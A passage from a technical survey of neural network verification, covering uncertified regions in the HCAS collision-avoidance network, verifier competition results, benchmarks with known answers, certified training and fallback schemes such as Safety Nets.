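Another option is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. Without models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 tasks, while CBMC settled 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that didn't exist. With library code from MUSL, CBMC's false reports fell to 25.

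A monDEQ has a further source of error because CRAFT certifies the exact fixpoint, while the deployed solver stops once its values barely change. In the small two-input example, the output after three steps is 0.050, while the exact output is 0.0385. Stopping that early could change the label wherever the exact lead is smaller than the error. Müller and colleagues note that the solver can get as close to the fixpoint as desired. They also show, for a program that calculates square roots, how to widen the certified range to cover the error from stopping early. Doing the same for HCAS would require a proven limit on its solver's error.

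### From observation to conclusion

The table assumes that the verifiers are sound and that any lead they prove is larger than the rounding and solver errors, except where it mentions those errors.

| Observation | Conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed program gives an input in the pocket another label | The instability is real | Whether it is an island or part of a larger region |
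| 30,000 uniform samples all get the surrounding label | Other labels probably fill less than one part in 10,000 of the sampled box | Whether a smaller island exists |
| A gradient attack finds no other label | The true minimum lead is no higher than the lowest lead found | Whether another label occurs |
| Smaller boxes certify the whole pocket | The original bound was too loose | Nothing about the label |
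| A tighter relaxation certifies the same boxes | The original bound was too loose | Nothing about the label |
| The bound keeps approaching zero from below as the boxes shrink | A tie or near-tie is likely | The sign of the minimum lead |
| The bound levels off below zero as the boxes shrink | An island is likely if leads at the box centres also approach or fall below zero; otherwise suspect the verifier | An input with another label |
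| A complete method finds a clearly positive minimum lead | The original bound was too loose | Nothing about the label |
| A complete method finds a minimum lead within the numerical error of zero | The label may depend on the program or hardware | What the deployed program does |
| A complete method reaches its time limit | None | Everything |

### Running the tests on the HCAS pocket

Müller and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so others could investigate the pocket. They would first have to rerun the domain splitting for headings from −90.5° to −89.5° and record the position and size of each uncertified box. They should also record the last lower bound CRAFT calculated for each box and whether it found an enclosure.

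Sampling would then take little time. Each solver step mainly multiplies the 100 hidden values by a 100-by-100 matrix, which takes 10,000 multiplications. If the solver needs 100 steps per input, 30,000 samples require about 30 billion multiplications, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The samples should cover the full range of headings as well as positions. A gradient attack with 20 starts of 50 steps against each of the four other advisories would take 4,000 steps per box.

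Splitting takes longer. Three rounds of halving all three sides produce up to 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 boxes from each uncertified one. CRAFT averaged 13.2 seconds per correctly classified image on an MNIST network with 100 hidden values. At that speed, 584 boxes would take about 2.1 hours, and a pocket of 50 uncertified boxes about four and a half days. HCAS would probably take less time because it has only three inputs, and boxes can run in parallel. Searching for better slopes would add time per box.

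If some boxes remained uncertified, the mixed-integer program would be the next step. Someone would have to write it for this network, and Müller and colleagues do not report trying this. Its results would need checking against errors in both the arithmetic and the fixpoint solver, especially if the smallest lead were tiny.

If any test found another advisory, one would still have to determine whether it formed an island. Proving that it did would require boxes certified for "strong right" on all sides of the pocket. The published map shows such boxes around the pocket within the slab, so the missing ones are at headings just below −90.5° and just above −89.5°. If some of those also failed, one would have to follow the uncertified area to further headings until certified boxes closed it off or it reached a larger region with the other advisory.

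## How often does an uncertified input turn out to be unstable?

Researchers often run both an attack and a verifier on the same images when testing a classifier, and the results give data on how often uncertified images are unstable. An image is unstable at a given ε if some input within ε of it gets a different label. The attack finds such an input for some images, the verifier proves that none exists for others, and the rest stay undecided.

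### The bracket between attack and proof

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose label stays the same everywhere within distance ε. Calculating it exactly usually takes too long, but two measurable figures bound it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a sound verifier certifies only robust images. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the attack fails to break. It is an upper bound, because every image the attack breaks is unstable.

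Müller and colleagues published both figures in 2023 for 100 MNIST images and a monDEQ with 40 hidden values. At ε = 0.05, the network labelled 99 of the images correctly. The attack broke 29 of these and CRAFT certified 36, which left 34 undecided. Robust accuracy was therefore between 36% and 70%. Of the 63 correctly labelled images without a certificate, at least 29 (46%) were unstable, and possibly all of them were.

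At ε = 0.01, 98 images survived the attack and CRAFT certified them all, so the lower and upper bounds on the number of stable images were equal. The one correctly labelled image without a certificate was unstable.

The network and the verifier were the same in both tests. With a larger ε, more neighbourhoods reach a decision boundary, so the attack breaks more images. The smallest margin in each neighbourhood also falls while the looseness usually grows, so the verifier can fail to certify more robust images, which count as false negatives. CRAFT had no false negatives at ε = 0.01 and from 0 to 34 at ε = 0.05, so a false-negative rate measured at one ε can't be assumed to hold at another.

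With at most one exception, CRAFT had certified the undecided images at ε = 0.01, so any change of label must lie between 0.01 and 0.05 from the image.

### Networks trained for certification

The bracket is much narrower for some recent networks. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that keeps their bounds tight, then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracies and timeouts. The refuted column below is the correctly labelled images minus the certified and undecided ones.

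| Dataset and ε | Network | Correct | Certified | Undecided | Refuted | Refuted share of correct but uncertified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 10.9% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 10.8% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 20.4% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 94% |
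| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 9.5% | 70% |

Across all six networks, 11,437 correctly labelled images lacked a certificate. About 8,443 of them (74%) were unstable, and the check timed out on the other 2,994. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

On CIFAR-10, fewer images were undecided at the larger ε, the reverse of the CRAFT result. This may be because CRAFT used the same network at both values of ε, while Kaulen trained separate networks for 2/255 and 8/255. Training for the larger ε probably made the network simpler and easier to verify. That training also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 points.

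Ranking networks by certified accuracy can also give the wrong order. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower than the standard network's. Robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may be more robust, since α,β-CROWN refuted almost the same share of images for both.

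The difference between these results and CRAFT's doesn't measure the effect of training alone, because CRAFT is an incomplete verifier and a monDEQ is a different kind of network.

Kaulen also selected 60 of these verification problems for the 2026 competition, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60, refuted 11 and left 22 (37%) undecided. That share is higher than the 5% on the full test sets mostly because of how he chose the problems.

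### How the choice of statements affects the shares

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 59% of 3,373 statements, refuted 35% and gave no correct answer for 6%. Of its 1,182 refutations, 662 came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which tests whether small text classifiers, meant as safety filters for chatbots, give the same label to all paraphrases of a sentence. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 68% of the statements, refuted 23% and gave no correct answer for 9%.

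Some proposers select statements by difficulty. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and kept a small proportion with known counterexamples. This helps explain why SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and a version of it with optimised slopes, proved none of the 200 statements. For a vision transformer benchmark, the team removed both the images that CROWN-style bounds could certify and those that an attack could break. No tool refuted any of the remaining 200 statements, but because of this selection, that result is little evidence of how often transformers are unstable.

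### The same statements with different verifiers

SuperSimple is useful for measuring false negatives because its method is basic. It runs a gradient attack, then tries to prove the statement with linear bounds, without ever splitting the problem. The next table compares it with α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks where α,β-CROWN settled every statement, so every false negative can be identified.

| Benchmark | True statements | False statements | True statements SuperSimple missed | Share of its unproved statements that were false |
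|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 121 | 29 | 1 | 97% |
| safeNLP | 418 | 662 | 257 | 72% |
| Sheared handwritten digits | 64 | 8 | 11 | 42% |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 47 | 85 | 36% |
| ReluSplitter | 96 | 24 | 68 | 26% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 59 | 1 | 45 | 2% |

With α,β-CROWN, the last column would be 100% in every row. When SuperSimple gave no proof, there was nearly always a real violation on the malware benchmark and almost never one on the taxiing benchmark.

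The ReluSplitter row shows how much the result depends on the verifier. ReluSplitter rewrites the network in an existing verification problem so that more of its ReLUs can switch, without changing what the network computes. The benchmark contains both original and rewritten networks. Seven tools, including SuperSimple, each found counterexamples to 24 statements, but they proved 96, 96, 84, 70, 58, 28 and 9 statements. The share of unproved statements that were false therefore ranged from 100% for the two best tools to 22% for the weakest.

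The same pattern holds across the main track, where SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On ordinary benchmarks, a simple attack finds most of the unstable inputs that any tool finds, so a stronger verifier mainly certifies more of the stable inputs.

These comparisons assume that the reported proofs are correct. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 statements, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 of the 200 statements, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere. The competition could penalise a false proof only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. No tool did so for ACT's transformer results, which may be right. Checking reported proofs like these requires problems with known answers.

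### Problems that are robust by construction

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* introduces VeriStress-GT, a program that generates networks, each with a mathematical proof that its label is constant in the given neighbourhood. If a verifier fails to certify one of these networks, the result is a false negative, and any counterexample it reports is wrong.

One construction, the paired-bias network, relies on the fact that a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. Two neurons receive the same value s but add different constants, b and c, with b larger than c. The difference

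ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)

is therefore never negative. The network averages many such differences, adds a positive constant Γ and uses the result as the correct class's score. All other scores are zero, so the margin is at least Γ everywhere.

A verifier that treats the two neurons separately ignores the dependence between them. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, b is 0.5, c is −0.5 and Γ is 0.1. The true minimum margin is 0.1. Interval arithmetic combines the first ReLU's lower limit of 0 with the second's upper limit of 0.5, so its bound is 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound, −0.025, but it is still negative. Splitting at the point where the second neuron switches proves the true minimum. But a 10-by-10 feature map with 10 pairs at each position has 1,000 differences, and a verifier may have to split many of them.

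The second construction uses mutually exclusive activation patterns. Each pair of neurons has inputs whose sum is fixed at a positive number, so they can't both be off. With one network input x between −1 and 1, the two neurons' inputs could be

z₁ = 0.1 + x and z₂ = 0.1 − x

The inputs to the two ReLUs in each pair always sum to 0.2, so the larger input is always at least 0.1. The larger ReLU output is therefore 0.1 + |x|, the same formula that produced an uncertified pocket without any decision boundary. The network uses the smallest of these values across all pairs as the correct class's score and sets the other scores to zero. Each ReLU can switch between active and inactive, so a verifier that bounds the neurons separately may allow both outputs in a pair to be zero at once, which never happens. With many pairs, this produces an uncertified pocket in many dimensions that is known to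 come from loose bounds.

The table below shows how many problems each verifier solved within 600 seconds, and it includes two further constructions. In one, the program calculates the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary and sets ε just below it, so the label is constant but the margin is tiny. In the other, every layer shrinks differences between inputs.

| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
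|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive activations | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | not supported |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| ε just below the exact distance | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Shrinking layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All five verifiers solved every problem with shrinking layers, but on the paired-bias networks each failed to solve at least ten of the 46 problems. No verifier was best on every construction. PyRAT solved all 14 problems with mutually exclusive activations, in 21 seconds on average, but NeuralSAT solved eight more problems than PyRAT when ε was just below the exact distance. So a second verifier is worth trying on an undecided input, even if it is weaker overall.

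α,β-CROWN solved the most problems, 193 of 225 when five other constructions are included. Every input it left unsolved was stable. These failure rates don't apply to ordinary networks, because the constructions are designed to target weaknesses of verifiers.

Comparison with the known answers also revealed errors in some verifiers. When ε was 0.999 times the exact distance to the boundary, they reported counterexamples that can't exist, often because of numerical tolerances. For ε = 0.05, the gap between the edge of the neighbourhood and the nearest boundary would be only about 0.00005. Such an error makes a stable input look unstable, so a reported counterexample needs checking before it counts towards the broken share.

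The researchers found the opposite error when they set ε slightly above the exact distance, so that a counterexample had to exist. This test exposed the bug, since corrected, that caused the false proofs mentioned earlier. The bug was in the handling of conditions joined by "or". Robustness with several rival classes involves such a condition, because it fails if the first rival wins, or the second, or any other.

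The paper also tries to explain why verifiers time out on ordinary benchmarks. One of its measures is the difference between the lowest margin found by sampling and the interval lower bound, divided by the size of the sampled margin. This ratio was at least 200,000 on 16 of 90 problems with MNIST networks, which the paper cites as evidence of extremely loose bounds. But a tiny sampled margin also makes the ratio large, so the ratio alone can't distinguish a loose bound from a near-tie.

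### Counterexamples that attacks miss

VeriStress-GT tests whether verifiers can prove true statements, while *SoundnessBench* tests whether they reject false ones that look true. Its training procedure hides planted counterexamples by running PGD and teaching the network to keep the correct label wherever the attack searches. A stronger attack can replace PGD in the training if one appears. The networks and data are small, but the benchmark revealed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

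The competition adopted the idea. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every statement in that year's version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 version also includes statements that appear to be true, so a tool can't score well just by never claiming a proof.

The 2026 version had 60 statements. Five tools each proved 14 of them, and SuperSimple proved 11. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 statements. Accuracy under attack would have been 100% if measured with SuperSimple's attack alone, even though at least three-quarters of the statements were false.

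The other tools were in between. Vibecheck refuted 39 statements, N2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. The organisers counted another eight answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

Ordinary training does not reward a network for having counterexamples that PGD misses, so a failed PGD attack is stronger evidence of robustness for ordinarily trained networks than it is here. Even so, the 34 undecided images in CRAFT's test should not be counted as robust just because 20 restarts of PGD failed to break them.

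### From test images to white areas on a map

Whether an input is unstable depends only on the network, the input and ε, but the verifier affects how many stable inputs also lack a certificate. A figure such as "74% of uncertified images were unstable" therefore applies to one combination of network, ε, verifier and time limit. On the ReluSplitter benchmark, changing only the verifier moved the share from 22% to 100%.

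Applying these shares to the white areas of a map would also be a mistake. Training tends to push decision boundaries away from images like those in the test set, but a map also covers inputs far from any data. The tests also use point certificates, while the HCAS map shows region certificates.

On a map of region certificates, the share of white boxes that contain a change of label also depends on box size. In the earlier example with margin x − 0.523 and a looseness of 10w², shrinking the box width w from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that share from a third to 100%. If the looseness is w instead, the share stays at a third.

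Those boxes all lie in a band along a known boundary, so even a correct estimate of the share that are unstable would not apply to a pocket. ACAS Xu is the benchmark closest to HCAS, and complete verifiers found a counterexample to every unproved statement there. But people chose those statements to express safety requirements, while the HCAS pocket is a place where an incomplete verifier stopped. To estimate how often such pockets are unstable, someone would have to collect many of them from maps of similar networks and test each one.

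## What can be done about the gaps?

More splitting and tighter bounds can certify gaps that exist only because the verifier's bounds are loose, but they take computing time. Besides changing the verifier, one can train a network that is easier to certify, accept a weaker guarantee that covers more inputs, or leave the gaps open and let something other than the network decide on inputs that fall in them.

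### Training a network that is easier to certify

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the correct class has a small or negative lead. With two classes, the usual formula is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the correct class's lead. To make a network stable within ε of each training image, one would like to lower the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss at any input within that distance. Calculating it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training programs use a substitute.

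Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack. This loss is never above the worst-case loss, and it can be below it because the attack may miss the worst input. Certified training instead puts a verifier's lower bound on m into the formula, which gives a loss that is never below the worst case. If an attack reduces the lead to 0.5 and the verifier's bound is −1, the two losses are 0.47 and 1.31. Training can lower the certified loss by raising the true minimum lead or by bringing the bound closer to it, so it favours weights for which the verifier's bound is tight.

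Changing a network's weights can greatly narrow the gap, even when the lead stays the same. In the earlier example, interval bounds on the lead ReLU(11x) − ReLU(10x) − 0.523 left a band 21 times as wide as exact bounds would. For inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − 0.523 gives the same lead, and interval bounds on it are exact.

According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), interval bounds work better in training than tighter bounds, even though they are the loosest, because they give a smoother loss. However, training on them alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so newer methods mix the certified and adversarial losses. MTL-IBP, for example, adds the certified loss, weighted by α, to the adversarial loss, weighted by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the losses above combine to 0.56. After training, a complete verifier tries to certify each test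 image.

De Palma compared adversarially trained networks with certifiably trained ones of the same design. The certifiably trained networks were slightly more accurate when they were also trained to match the internal values of the adversarially trained ones.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
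| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

(The last column covers fewer images than the others, which is how a certified accuracy can exceed the accuracy under attack.)

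On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified training lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.7 points and raised certified accuracy to 64%, from about 1% for an adversarially trained network. It did not necessarily make the network more robust, because the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%, and the certified-trained network's is between about 64% and 71%. Much of the uncertified area that disappeared may already have been stable. At ε = 8/255, certified training lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 points.

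These costs have fallen recently, but not everywhere. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several training methods automatically and compared the results with CTBench, a 2025 benchmark. The table shows one of their settings for MTL-IBP on each task:

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy, 2025 | Certified accuracy, 2025 | Ordinary accuracy, 2026 | Certified accuracy, 2026 |
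|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8% | 64.4% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Progress has nearly stopped at ε = 8/255, where training on interval bounds had already reached 35.0% certified accuracy in 2021. Kaulen and colleagues also warn that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the reported results. They did the same to keep their own results comparable. When they repeated the tuning on images held out from the training set, the results were nearly always worse.

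A single pair of accuracies also doesn't show how far a method can trade one for the other. With another method, SABR, Kaulen and colleagues reached 80.2% ordinary and 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 with one setting, and 82.0% and 64.1% with another. They therefore recommend comparing whole trade-off curves. A user who can tolerate a few more uncertified inputs may get a noticeably more accurate network.

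Certified training can't remove the band of width ε on each side of a boundary. For a network that imitates a table, it can also impose requirements that no network can meet. If ε is more than half the distance between two neighbouring grid points with different advisories, the boxes around them overlap, and points in the overlap would need two different labels.

### Requiring stability only where the classifier is confident

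Since no classifier is stable right beside a decision boundary, a guarantee for the whole input space must exempt some inputs. One option is to exempt the inputs where the classifier is unsure, by requiring that

if the predicted class leads by at least κ at x, every input within ε of x has the same label as x

where κ is a chosen confidence threshold. In the classifier with the lead x − 0.523, any input where either class leads by at least 0.1 is at least 0.1 from the boundary. The statement is therefore true for κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, and a single proof covers the whole input space. If K is a Lipschitz bound for the lead, the statement holds whenever κ is greater than Kε.

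This guarantee can hold even if the network has an island. In the earlier example, where class A leads class B by |s| − 0.01, B wins between −0.01 and 0.01, but never by more than 0.01. With κ = 0.1, the whole island is therefore exempt. Every input where A leads by at least 0.1 is at least 0.1 from the island, so the guarantee holds for ε = 0.09. The guarantee does rule out an island less than 2ε wide in which the other label leads by κ or more at the centre, because the centre would be a confident input less than ε from a boundary.

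The guarantee does not cover inputs whose lead is below the threshold, and a confident label may still be wrong. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves every label unchanged but makes every lead ten times as large, so more inputs count as confident and the same guarantee may become false.

### Allowing changes between related labels

Some label changes do little harm. For example, a satellite image of a highway crossing a river could reasonably be labeled either "highway" or "river". Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, therefore certify a set of labels when they can't certify a single one.

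Relaxed top-K robustness requires that, for some k no larger than K, the same k classes have the highest scores, in any order, at every input within ε. Suppose three classes score 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and no class can gain more than 0.4 on another within ε. The second class might overtake the first, but the third can't overtake either, so the top two form a stable set. If the scores were 3.0, 1.1 and 1.0, the top two might not be stable, but the top one would be. The definition accepts any k up to K to cover both cases.

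Affinity robustness also requires the stable set to lie within a group of labels chosen in advance. Leino and Fredrikson built both tests into GloRo networks, which abstain when they can't give a guarantee. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten kinds of land use, the ordinary GloRo network abstained on 20.4% of test images. Allowing sets of up to three labels reduced this to 7.3%. A stricter version, which let each class share a set only with "highway" and "river", abstained on 17.0%.

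The share of images with a correct certificate rose from 74.9% to 90.8% for sets of up to three labels. But larger sets make a correct certificate easier to achieve, since the right label only has to be in the set.

Leino and Fredrikson also tried affinity robustness on ACAS Xu. They ordered the advisories from hard left through left, straight on and right to hard right, and allowed neighbouring advisories to share a certificate. An input could be certified for "left or hard left", but not for "left or right". They generated random inputs and labelled them with a public network because the original ACAS Xu data are not public. At ε = 0.01, their new network correctly certified 74.9% of inputs and abstained on 19.5%. They report no result for the ordinary guarantee on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the relaxation improved the results.

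Leino and Fredrikson's network is faster. It checks each input in a single run, while Gopinath and colleagues needed an average of 7.6 hours for each region they proved safe under the same rule. The comparison somewhat favours the new network, because Leino and Fredrikson trained it to be easy to certify, while Gopinath and colleagues analysed an existing one.

On a map of HCAS, this kind of guarantee could fill much of the band between "weak left" and "strong left" with a third colour meaning "either". The band between "strong left" and "strong right" would stay white. A stretch of "strong left" inside "weak left", like the one Sotoudeh and Thakur found in an ACAS Xu network, could also get a certificate, although it may be an error. If one certificate may cover both "clear of conflict" and "weak left", a small sensor error can still determine whether the aircraft turns at all.

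### Using the table where the network has no certificate

A Safety Net replaces the network's answer wherever a certificate is missing, without changing the network or the guarantee. Damour and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for a reduced version of ACAS Xu, with both aircraft's speeds fixed and no time left until the loss of vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues describe how it works.

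Damour and colleagues checked the 304,000 boxes with DeepPoly and then with the complete solvers Reluplex and Planet. They stored the table's entries for every box they could not confirm. In flight, the program returns the table's advisory if the input lies in a stored box and otherwise runs the network.

The network and the table agreed at rates of 95.4% and 95.8% in the two best configurations. These rates are not comparable with the 82.8% certified on HCAS, because here a box can pass even if a decision boundary crosses it. The stored entries took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

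In such a system, a loose bound requires more storage but does not endanger the aircraft. The program stores every box where the verifier fails to prove the network right, whether or not the network is actually wrong there, and uses the table's advisory in all of them. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved 39 fewer CIFAR-100 statements than α,β-CROWN. If the statements had been boxes backed by a trusted table, the system using PyRAT would have stored 39 more boxes, and its answers would have been just as safe. The system could handle an HCAS pocket the same way before anyone knew what caused it.

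With the fallback, using a fast, loose verifier instead of a slow, tight one only increases the memory needed, because the program has to store more boxes. But the fallback doesn't protect against an unsound verifier. If a verifier wrongly confirms a box, the program won't store it and will use the network's wrong advisory there.

### Checking grid points instead of boxes

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS without a verifier. They ran each network at every grid point of its table and stored the points where the network's advisory differed from the table's. This is practical because the tables are finite.

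| System | Networks | Grid points | Average agreement | Size of networks | Size of stored points | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 2,151,680 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 36,481,185 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point by construction, and a worse network only increases the number of stored points. The VCAS networks disagree with the table at about 810,000 points, and storing these takes up more than 99% of the system's memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes).

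They compare both systems with a 4-gibibyte table for ACAS X. The HCAS version is almost a thousand times smaller, but the ACAS X table covers a much larger problem. The Safety Nets return only an advisory for the nearest grid point. A plain array with one byte per grid point could do the same in 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the current Safety Net. The results therefore show that the method works, but not that it saves memory on these two tables.

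Agreement at the grid points does not verify the network's outputs between them. If the HCAS headings are 9° apart, a network could match the table at −99° and −90° and still give the opposite advisory at −94°.

Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding every input to the nearest grid point before running the network. At a heading of −90.3°, the program runs the network at −90°, so an island at −90.3° has no effect. But the aircraft then receives an advisory for a slightly different encounter from the one it is in. If the grid's bearings are 9° apart, rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that moves its assumed position by about 785 feet, which is more than the 500-foot radius of a near-collision.

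The original tables reduce this error by interpolating scores between grid points. Rounding removes the interpolation, and Christensen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover how this affects safety. They leave the extension from grid points to continuous intervals for future work.

### When there is no trusted fallback

A Safety Net needs a trusted answer for every input that it withholds from the network. The collision-avoidance table provides one because it is the specification that the network imitates. No such table exists for photographs, and having one would make the classifier unnecessary.

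The program can instead pass uncertified images to a person, but a loose bound can leave that person with many images to check. In Leino and Fredrikson's experiments, an ordinary GloRo network abstained on 64% of CIFAR-100 test images, and certifying sets of labels within one of the dataset's 20 broader categories reduced this only to 60%. A second classifier could handle the remaining images faster, but without its own certificate, its answers might still be unsafe.

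Abstaining does not solve the problem in a collision-avoidance system that has no fallback, because the aircraft must still do something, and even "clear of conflict" is advice to carry on.

### Does a certificate make a classifier secure?

A classifier may be insecure even if every input has a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers present certificates as protection against attackers, although a deployed classifier may receive inputs that someone has already altered. The classifier can then give such an input the wrong label with a valid certificate.

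Suppose the label changes at 0.50 and ε is 0.05. An attacker moves an input from 0.48 to 0.56, a distance of 0.08, which is more than ε. Every input between 0.51 and 0.61 has the same label, so the altered input gets a correct point certificate even though the attack changed its label. If attackers cannot move an input by more than 0.05, the certificate is useful even for an altered input, because it proves that the original had the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the original label may have been wrong too.

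The attacker may also change the input in a way the certificate doesn't cover. A certificate for a straight-line distance of 0.5 on an MNIST image protects against changing all 784 pixels by up to 0.018 each (0.5/√784 ≈ 0.018). An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.05 may exceed that distance. Rotating or shifting an image can change pixels by much more, in a way that a person would hardly notice.

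Publishing certificates can help an attacker, because no counterexample lies within a certified radius and the attacker can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other defences.

They discuss two objections to their argument. The first is that partial protection is still better than none. They agree, but answer that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for technical users, who can deal with these limits. They answer that non-technical people will also rely on the results and need to know what a certificate covers. Both answers concern how people describe and use certificates, not the mathematics, and the paper does not measure how often users overestimate them.

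The argument applies less strongly to HCAS. There the disturbance may be sensor error, which engineers can measure, and a Safety Net checks the network for stability and compares it with the table. An attacker who falsifies the sensor data could still make the system give an advisory that is correct for the false data rather than for the actual encounter.

Cullen and colleagues go further and call the absence of a certificate the only reliable, actionable information that these methods currently provide. That claim is hard to reconcile with the competition results, in which weaker verifiers failed to prove many true statements. A missing certificate is a reason to investigate an input, but it does not reliably indicate that the input is unstable.
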